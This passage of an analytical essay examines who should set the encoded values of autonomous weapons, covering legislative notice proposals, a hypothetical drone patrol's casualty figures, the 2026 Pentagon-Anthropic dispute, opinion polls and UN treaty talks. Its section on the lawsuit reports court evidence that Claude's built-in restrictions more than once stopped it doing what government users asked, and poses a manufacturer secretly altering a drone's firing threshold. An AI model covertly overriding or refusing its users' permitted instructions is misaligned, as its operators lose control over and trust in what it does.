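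That reasoning is persuasive for pensions or pollution, where the people harmed live in the legislator's district. The families of the bus passengers live abroad, can't vote, and may not know which country's drone was overhead. Soldiers might have raised the alarm about a bad order, but the army has replaced them with a machine. Journalists and human rights groups can raise it after a disaster as large as the one in Minab. But they may never notice a confidence threshold that kills three people a week on different roads, and only a patrol would find that kind of harm.

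### A notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose a way to make patrols cheaper. Their paper concerns autonomous cyber weapons, software that can attack computer systems without a person approving each attack, but most of the proposal would also apply to drones. They contend that no national legislature has reviewed a decision to authorise such a weapon before the weapon acted.

Malik and colleagues support this with three cases. Stuxnet was a computer worm, built by the United States and Israel, that damaged Iranian centrifuges. NotPetya was Russian malware that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Volt Typhoon was a Chinese campaign to penetrate American infrastructure. Only Stuxnet is evidence of a failure of democratic oversight, because nobody expects the Russian or Chinese legislature to restrain its government. They also describe Volt Typhoon as driven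 by AI, although security researchers have mostly described people working by hand with tools already on the networks. Their argument does not depend on these cases, because it rests mainly on what the statutes allow.

Under the proposal, a government that authorised an offensive autonomous operation with possible effects on civilian infrastructure would have 72 hours to notify a designated legislative committee with access to secrets. The notice would have to contain:

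- confirmation that the government had established internally who deployed the system and who was in command
- confirmation that it had assessed proportionality
- the range of targets and the foreseeable collateral effects

The committee would publish a finding, with secret details removed, so that citizens could judge whether the authorisation was justified. The government would not have to hand over the secret evidence itself, and the finding would carry no legal penalty.

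A ministry could easily fill in such a form without having done the work, so the committee could question, in closed session, the people who carried out the internal review. Malik and colleagues reason that a false document is easy to write, but several officials would find it hard to keep up a false story through repeated questioning. Failure to notify would trigger a separate duty to report. They admit that questioning officials is a police patrol in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and that legislators tend to neglect patrols. They argue that a dated notice works like an alarm, because it replaces an endless duty to go looking with a limited duty to respond. They know of no direct test of this idea among committees that handle secrets.

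Malik and colleagues then examined six existing bodies to see which could receive a notice. They scored each on its legal access to secrets, its power to compel evidence, meet in closed session and publish findings, and its authority over AI or cyber operations. Five of the six had at least some access to secrets and could meet in private, but exceptions in the statutes made this result less encouraging.

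| Body | Main obstacle to receiving the notice |
|---|---|
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | It and the prime minister must agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| Australia's Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France's parliamentary intelligence delegation | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
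| Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India's Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to secret briefings |
| The US congressional intelligence committees | They can receive notice of covert action, but military operations follow other rules |

Only the American committees could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for some operations. Malik and colleagues think this pattern arose because governments agreed to share secrets with legislators on condition that legislators kept out of operations in progress. As a result, the laws that grant access also limit it.

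As a check, the researchers had three separate instances of a language model code the same bodies without seeing the paper. All three agreed on 30 of 36 entries and coded only the American committees as able to receive a notice. Their entries exactly matched the researchers' only 53% of the time, mostly because they wrote "partial" where the researchers had written "yes". This is modest support, because models trained on similar text may share the same misreadings.

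The British entry makes the law sound stricter than it is. The Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets the committee consider an operation if the prime minister asks it to, or if the agencies volunteer the information. A British government could therefore already send the notice if it wanted to, but it has no duty to do so. The proposal is meant for governments that would prefer not to send one.

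Malik and colleagues see Canada's rules as a model for reform. A Canadian minister can stop the parliamentary security committee from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would harm national security, but the minister has to give reasons, and the restriction ends when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would also require the notice to be sent at the time of authorisation, so that somebody outside the government would already have it even if the minister delayed the committee's review while the operation was running.

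The United States would need the smallest change. By law, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of sensitive military operations within 48 hours. Malik and colleagues describe this category as centred on attacks against specific individuals. By that description, the patrol might not count, because nobody has chosen whom it will kill. Malik and colleagues mention only quarterly briefings on military cyber operations, but a separate law also requires written notice of sensitive ones within 48 hours.

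### What a notice about the patrol would contain

Suppose the army authorises 60 patrols over 30 days. A ministry that wanted to reveal as little as possible could write: "The army will use a drone against military trucks on the valley road. We have identified the responsible unit and commander. Lawyers have assessed proportionality. Attacks may harm civilians near the trucks." This arguably meets all three of the proposal's requirements, but a legislator would learn almost nothing from it, not even how many patrols the army had authorised or for how long.

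A useful notice would draw on the review file and include figures for the whole authorisation. In this invented version, the staff assume one bystander's death for every four attacks on trucks, and two deaths whenever the drone attacks a civilian vehicle by mistake:

1. One drone will fly 60 patrols of 30 minutes each. Nobody can recall it after launch.
2. It may attack military trucks inside the attached map boundary. Major A chose the strict confidence setting after comparing it with a looser one.
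3. We expect 360 attacks on military trucks and 18 on civilian vehicles.
4. General B set a casualty threshold of five expected civilian deaths per strike. We expect about 126 civilian deaths in total, 90 of them bystanders and 36 in vehicles attacked by mistake.
5. Testers did not include green buses with roof racks, which use this road daily.
6. Colonel C has read these figures and can cancel any flight.

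The fourth item is needed because the threshold alone would mislead. A threshold of five deaths per attack would allow up to 1,800 deaths across 360 attacks, so a committee that had only the threshold couldn't tell whether an operation was likely to kill 126 civilians or more than ten times as many. The fifth item might save the people on the bus, since a member from a rural district could well ask how the drone would classify a bus with luggage on top.

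It also matters that the notice covers all 60 patrols. The chance of attacking a civilian vehicle on one patrol is 26%, so a minister could sincerely hope that it would not happen. Over 60 patrols, the chance of attacking no civilian vehicles is about one in 66 million. Sixty separate notices would each describe only a moderate risk, and would probably overwhelm the committee with paperwork.

### Speed, secrecy and party loyalty

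Armed forces object that war moves too fast for committees. The 72-hour limit allows for this by letting the operation start before notice is given, but that makes it a weak check on a drone. At two flights a day, the patrol would fly six times before the deadline and attack an average of 1.8 civilian vehicles. The objection is strong for the order to fly, which a commander may have to give within minutes of a report, but much weaker for the encoded rules, most of which engineers, testers and senior commands set weeks or years earlier. A law could require notice of the settings when the ministry approves the weapon, and notice of the order to fly within 72 hours. An urgent change to the settings could take effect at once if the ministry reported it within a day.

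The case for secrecy is stronger for some facts than for others. An enemy who learned that the drone holds fire above five expected civilian deaths could avoid attack by parking beside six civilians. That justifies keeping the figure from the public, but not from a committee that meets in private. Knowing how many attacks on civilian vehicles testers expect would help an enemy far less, and knowing how many occurred last year would hardly help at all. Malik and colleagues rightly separate what a committee sees from what it publishes, though they leave the choice of which details to publish to the government's classification rules.

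They also exempt defensive systems, to avoid discouraging their use. That exemption needs careful wording for drones, because a government could call the patrol defensive on the grounds that it stops trucks carrying rockets to the front. Malik and colleagues identify a similar loophole in their own design. If the duty began only once the government had formally established who was in command, the government could avoid the duty by never formally establishing it. They would therefore tie the duty to the authorisation itself.

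Party loyalty may be the hardest problem to solve by drafting rules. When the Kunduz inquiry ended in 2011, the governing parties largely defended the colonel's decision and the opposition condemned it. A committee that the governing party controls may receive a frank notice about the patrol and ask nothing, while opponents may leak it to embarrass a minister. Germany's rule that a quarter of the defence committee can force an inquiry guards well against the first danger, because the governing majority can't prevent the questions even if it can outvote the conclusions. Leaks are less of a threat if the notice leaves out details that would help an enemy, and the expected totals contain few of them.

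A notice also makes legislators share responsibility. A member who has read that the army expects 126 civilian deaths can't later claim not to have been told. Some legislators would prefer to avoid that responsibility, so it would be unwise to let committees choose whether to receive notices. The law could also require committees to record whether they questioned anyone about each notice, so that voters could at least find out.

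## Who is entitled to choose the values

The general who set the patrol's casualty threshold at five had the power to do so, and a parliamentary committee might have the power to change it. Having that power does not settle who ought to decide. The drone's manufacturer could refuse to supply a weapon with that setting. Voters pay for the drone and gain whatever safety it brings. The people who live along the road have the most to lose. Other governments may want a rule that binds every army.

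### A supplier that refused

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, took a dispute of this kind to court. In July 2025 the Pentagon had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

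In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts, so that suppliers could not add their own limits. The same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic is said to have asked how the forces had used Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict some operations. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms for the Pentagon, but it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

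On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of military systems, and to bar defence contractors from working with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts in March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation challenged there. In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model (Huamani 2026, *Judge*).

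The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court to hear the case. The second ruling did not overturn the first, because each concerned a different law, but the judges plainly disagreed about the government's motives.

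### Two refusals that can both be right

The government's best argument is that nobody elected Anthropic. A company that sells software to an army and keeps control over how the army uses it is making military policy, and voters cannot remove its directors. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority of the appeals court in Washington wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. The judges also had practical evidence that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an operation already under way.

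A commander would worry about a manufacturer secretly changing a weapon's moral rules. Suppose the maker of the patrol drone disapproves of a threshold of five bystander deaths and secretly lowers it to two. The general then sends the drone to stop a rocket truck, expecting it to accept four bystander deaths, but it returns without firing. People in the town may die because the manufacturer made a moral decision without the general's knowledge.

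Anthropic's best argument is that a firm need not build what it thinks unreliable or wrong. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The people who trained a model are well placed to know its faults, and we would think badly of an engineer who kept quiet about a weak bridge because the customer outranked him. The company based its objection to domestic surveillance on fundamental rights rather than reliability.

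These arguments conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuits. A company may refuse to sell its product without conditions, and a government may refuse to accept them. Anthropic stated its conditions openly, unlike the imaginary manufacturer, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. The government therefore has a strong case for keeping Claude out of its own targeting systems. It has a much weaker case for forbidding a contractor that makes boots from using Claude for its accounts. Hegseth's order against doing any business with Anthropic would have done that, but Lin blocked it.

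An "any lawful use" clause would not have put the Pentagon in charge of the values in its weapons. The clause removes the restrictions written in a contract, but the supplier's staff still control the labelling and often the confidence threshold. If no vendor should set military policy, officials need to make or at least approve those choices.

The Pentagon may be unable to evaluate AI models as it would a piece of hardware. Government lawyers argued at a hearing in July that the models are too "staggeringly enormous and opaque" for that. This opacity is a reason to distrust a supplier who might interfere with a model, but it is also a reason not to let the model select targets, whoever supplies it, which is close to Amodei's point. The dispute was partly about future uses, since as of April the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous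 weapon.

A supplier's refusal gives the people on the road only weak protection. It lasts until the company reverses its decision or changes owners, and it has little effect if a competitor accepts the contract. Companies with bad values are equally free to refuse. One could refuse to install a limit on civilian deaths because the limit would make its drone look less effective than a rival's.

### Leaving it to Congress

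Some legislators thought neither Hegseth nor Amodei should decide, and called on Congress to set rules for military AI. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. A statute would also bind every supplier and the next defence secretary, unlike a contract, which binds only the two parties who sign it.

"Any lawful use" makes this view more persuasive, because the law sets neither a casualty threshold nor a minimum confidence level, so a clause that permits whatever is lawful leaves those choices to the executive. If Congress doesn't legislate, a secretary can truthfully describe casualty thresholds of zero, five and perhaps fifteen as lawful for some target. In April the Congressional Research Service noted that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. It listed options for Congress, including writing the existing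 directive into law, requiring more notices and withholding money, and the committees took up some of these in their drafts of the 2027 defence bill.

Congress has a better claim than a company or a cabinet secretary to choose the patrol's limits. Its members argue in public and represent people who disagree with one another. But all those people are Americans, and if the road is abroad, the passengers on the green bus have no representative in Congress. A legislature's authority comes from its voters, so it is important to know what they would accept.

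### What voters would accept

The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In 2015, the polling firm YouGov had presented a national sample of Americans with a fictional war. In the scenario, Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can either push on to Tehran, which would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrendering. Different participants read different estimates of the civilian deaths.

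| Proposed attack on Mashhad | Expected Iranian civilian deaths | Americans who preferred it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 67% |

Multiplying the deaths by 20 reduced support by only eight percentage points. Even with 2 million deaths, nearly 60% of participants said they would approve if the president chose the nuclear strike. The attack would be a war crime because its purpose is to kill civilians. Supporting it at the lower death toll in the table means accepting five Iranian civilian deaths for each American soldier saved, and supporting it at the higher toll means accepting a hundred.

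Later studies complicate the result. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the conventional version with changes. They found that most Americans believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that fewer supported the bombing when first prompted to think about law or ethics. The original survey offered a choice between two terrible options and left out the law, which a president's advisers would presumably raise. But Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later found considerable support for such strikes in Britain, France and Israel, so the willingness is not limited to Americans.

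Both results can be true. People may hold a principle sincerely and forget it when they have to weigh the lives of 20,000 of their own soldiers against those of strangers. A government that wanted approval for a high casualty threshold could therefore get it by choosing what the poll mentions, and its opponents could get the opposite result in the same way. Neither poll would show what voters would think after a week of hearing evidence.

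Polls seem to show that the public is cautious about autonomous weapons. Around the end of 2020, Ipsos surveyed almost 19,000 people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On average, 62% opposed using these weapons in war, 21% supported it and 17% were unsure. In the United States, 55% were opposed.

This opposition depends heavily on circumstances. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, reported two survey experiments in 2016. Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when the weapons would protect American troops. In a more recent American experiment, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that people's attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone they thought autonomous weapons would be compared with human-controlled ones.

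The error rate is a sensible reason to change one's mind, because it bears directly on how many civilians will die. Protecting one's own troops is a legitimate reason too, but it also moved people to accept the destruction of Mashhad. Voters who dislike autonomous weapons in general might still accept a high threshold for a particular drone if a minister told them it would keep soldiers off the road.

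Ilse Verdiesen, then a Dutch army officer studying at Delft University of Technology, surveyed soldiers and civilian staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Participants read about attacks by either an autonomous weapon or a drone with a human operator, and rated them on values such as trust, blame, harm and human dignity. They felt more anxious about the autonomous weapon and thought it less respectful of the dignity of human life. This suggests that people who work in defence also worry about dignity. But all the participants worked for one country's defence ministry, and engineers cannot work out where to set a threshold from ratings of anxiety.

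### What a majority cannot give away

Suppose that 60% of voters approve of the patrol's threshold of five after hearing a fair account of it. The ministry can cite that approval to anyone at home who complains about the money, but it doesn't justify the threshold to the bus passengers' families.

A majority can, within limits, accept risks and costs for its own society, but it cannot consent on behalf of people outside it. If a town votes to empty its sewage into a river, the village downstream has the same complaint whether the vote was close or unanimous. Similarly, on every account of civilian immunity discussed earlier, civilians' protection from attack belongs to them, so a foreign electorate can't waive it.

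Voters still have something to decide. An army might be able to defend a limit of either zero or two civilian deaths for a strike on a certain class of truck, and the stricter limit would let more trucks reach the front. The country's soldiers and taxpayers would bear much of that burden, so they have a good claim to choose between the two limits, but not to allow fifteen deaths for a load of spare tyres. A poll would be a poor way to make even the permissible choice, because the study of proportionality described earlier found that laypeople's answers hardly changed with facts such as the value of the target.

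Letting anybody tighten the limits and nobody loosen them is roughly right for rules about whom an army may aim at. A casualty threshold is less simple, because holding fire also harms people, including the townspeople under the rockets. Those townspeople can vote if they live in the country that sends the drone, but if they are foreigners whom that country is trying to protect, they have no more say than the people beside the truck.

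### People with no vote

Many democratic theorists think that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. In a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that this principle, applied consistently, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost every decision. Few decisions affect people more than a rule about how many of them may die, so anyone who accepts the principle at all should apply it to the valley road.

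Giving the residents a vote would do little for them. If the country flying the drone has 40 million voters, the invented district's 10,000 people would make up 0.025% of the enlarged electorate, and their votes would matter only if the result were extremely close. Giving them a veto instead would let a hostile population block a war of self-defence. The residents need limits that no majority can override and a way to tell the people who apply those limits what is happening on the road.

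Local people know things the staff don't. A bus driver could have told the army about the green buses with roof racks that the testers left out. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, explains in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) why engineers overlook this. A weapon can hit what it is aimed at while the people using it are wrong about who is there. Better guidance improves the weapon's aim but doesn't help its users identify who is there, because they do that using categories such as "militant" or "military truck" that outsiders have imposed on the place.

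Suchman's earlier work, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, belonged to a movement for participatory design, in which the people who will work with a machine help to design it. This approach is awkward to extend to people whom a machine may kill, because nobody can ask villagers in enemy territory to comment on a target profile without revealing it to the enemy, and a villager who helped might be shot as a spy. But an army could ask refugees from the district, aid workers and bus companies how people use the road without revealing anything about the drone. A parliamentary committee could hear the same witnesses before considering a notice.

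This sort of participation does little if nobody has to act on it. Médecins Sans Frontières did what people at risk can do to influence a targeting decision when it gave the American military the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz, but an American aircraft still attacked the hospital in 2015.

Afghans sometimes had more influence when their government spoke for them. After years of protest over night raids on homes, President Hamid Karzai's government obtained an agreement in April 2012 that let Afghan forces lead the raids and gave Afghan officials authority to approve them. Karzai had this leverage because American forces were fighting in his country with his government's consent. An enemy government has no such influence, and the people living under it may have had no part in choosing it.

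### The dictates of public conscience

One sentence in international law, the Martens clause, appears to give everyone's moral opinion some weight. It is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate at the 1899 Hague peace conference. Its modern form, in Additional Protocol I, provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

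The Martens clause began as a way to resolve a dispute among delegates over how armies should treat civilians who took up arms against an occupier. Belgium and other small states, which expected to be the ones occupied, feared that detailed rules would favour the great powers. Martens proposed that gaps in the treaty should not leave such people at the mercy of military commanders.

Human Rights Watch and other campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause because they offend human dignity and most people oppose them. The International Court of Justice lent this approach some support in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. But the judges did not conclude from it that nuclear weapons were always illegal.

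Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On the most modest reading, it is a reminder that customary law still applies to matters a treaty doesn't cover. Others use it to choose between two plausible interpretations of a rule, for example to read "everything feasible" strictly when a drone can't be recalled. The most ambitious reading makes public conscience a source of law that can prohibit a weapon by itself. Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge and scholar, examined the history in 2000 and found little support for that reading in what states and courts had done.

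Horowitz argued from his 2016 experiments that it was too early to claim that the public conscience had condemned autonomous weapons, because opposition fell so readily when the circumstances changed. If conscience meant whatever a majority said in a survey, the clause might also excuse the bombing of Mashhad. A defender of the clause can reply that conscience means considered judgement rather than a first reaction, and that the relevant public is all of humanity, including people in Mashhad. This is a better reading of the words, and it means that no national poll can establish what the clause requires.

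The clause is most useful to the patrol's potential victims because it establishes that an act isn't permitted just because no treaty forbids it. A ministry therefore can't claim that it may choose any casualty threshold it likes for its software because no treaty mentions such thresholds. Setting a definite limit would take an agreement among states.

### The last night in Geneva

States have discussed such an agreement for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its expert group finished a report in early September 2026, which the chair presented as a compromise that was nobody's preferred outcome. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the United States, Russia and some others had insisted on changes to widely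 supported passages. The final text covered only the law of armed conflict instead of all international law. It no longer mentioned ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, explainability or traceability, and it no longer included the clauses on predictability and reliability.

Traceability would have helped most in identifying who chose each encoded rule. A state can keep records of these choices without a treaty, but if it doesn't, other governments have no agreed text to cite.

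The convention's parties met in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a group that wanted a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

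*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the last two days of the talks. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disagreement. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

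The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Løvold thinks states that want such rules will have to seek them elsewhere. The mandate is some progress, since the group will now draft an instrument and not just "elements" of one. But the states that oppose binding rules can still veto them in 2028.

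### Why two powers resisted

Russia and the United States gave reasons for their position at a preparatory meeting in September, according to its automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. He accepted that people must control the weapons but said each state should decide how. The American delegate wanted more detailed work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges between states about how they follow it.

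Outside the talks, the United States worked to avoid a treaty. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who said that the American position had hardened over six months and that Washington preferred something closer to guidelines. American diplomats formally approached at least six countries for support. India and Turkey also favoured relying on existing law.

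India's delegate made the strongest case for leaving room for national choice, pointing out that states face different security conditions. A country with a hostile army on its border may have good reasons to accept risks that New Zealand would not. Several governments that disagree about binding rules, including South Africa and South Korea, wanted to keep the talks in this convention because the major military powers belong to it. A treaty without those powers might restrict mainly the states least likely to use the weapons.

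The residents of the valley would answer that different security conditions justify different armies, but that the rules about whether a bus may be burned should be the same. They might add that Russia's formula lets each state choose its preferred form of human control, so the patrol's army could comply by having a commander choose the road. Existing law answers them better because it already forbids attacks on civilians everywhere. Its weakness is that each state interprets it in secret when setting a threshold.

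Supporters of a treaty have another route. Any party to the convention can propose a conference on a new protocol, which would be open to all states. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the conference must take place if 65 parties agree. Panama raised the possibility in September. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations that month, which would be enough, but some of them may not want to proceed against the wishes of the United States and Russia.

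States wrote the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the convention. Survivors of both weapons campaigned for the treaties and spoke to the delegates, which is the closest that people at risk from a weapon have come to helping write its rules. Such rules can be fragile. In 2025 five European neighbours of Russia decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared an invasion.

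For foreign civilians, negotiations among states have one advantage over a national parliament, because their own government takes part. Pakistan, where American drones carried out hundreds of strikes between 2004 and 2018, told the November conference that its decision would determine whether the convention remained credible. Pakistanis have no such representation in Congress or the Bundestag. Representation by governments is still imperfect, since some bomb their own citizens and many do not ask them what they want.

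### What a treaty would take out of national hands

The most specific proposals are two additions to the experts' draft that the ICRC suggested in August. The first would ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and weapons whose target profile represents a person. No government could then decide for itself to build a drone that seeks out and attacks soldiers. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a drone would not endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons.

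That ban would still allow the patrol because its target profile describes trucks, even though their drivers would die. The other addition would restrict the patrol more, by limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Earlier versions of the draft contained this limit, but the August version did not. It would allow attacks on a purpose-built rocket launcher but not on a civilian lorry that the army had hired for a week. The drone can't distinguish an army truck from one the army has sold to a farmer, so a careful government might have to remove ordinary trucks from the target list.

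A treaty like this would therefore settle much of one encoded rule, the target class, but leave most of the others unchanged. Neither addition sets a minimum confidence or a maximum number of expected civilian deaths, so the general could still enter five deaths for a rocket launcher. States could go further by setting that maximum at zero for weapons that nobody can recall after launch, which wouldn't require them to agree on how many civilian deaths a truck is worth.
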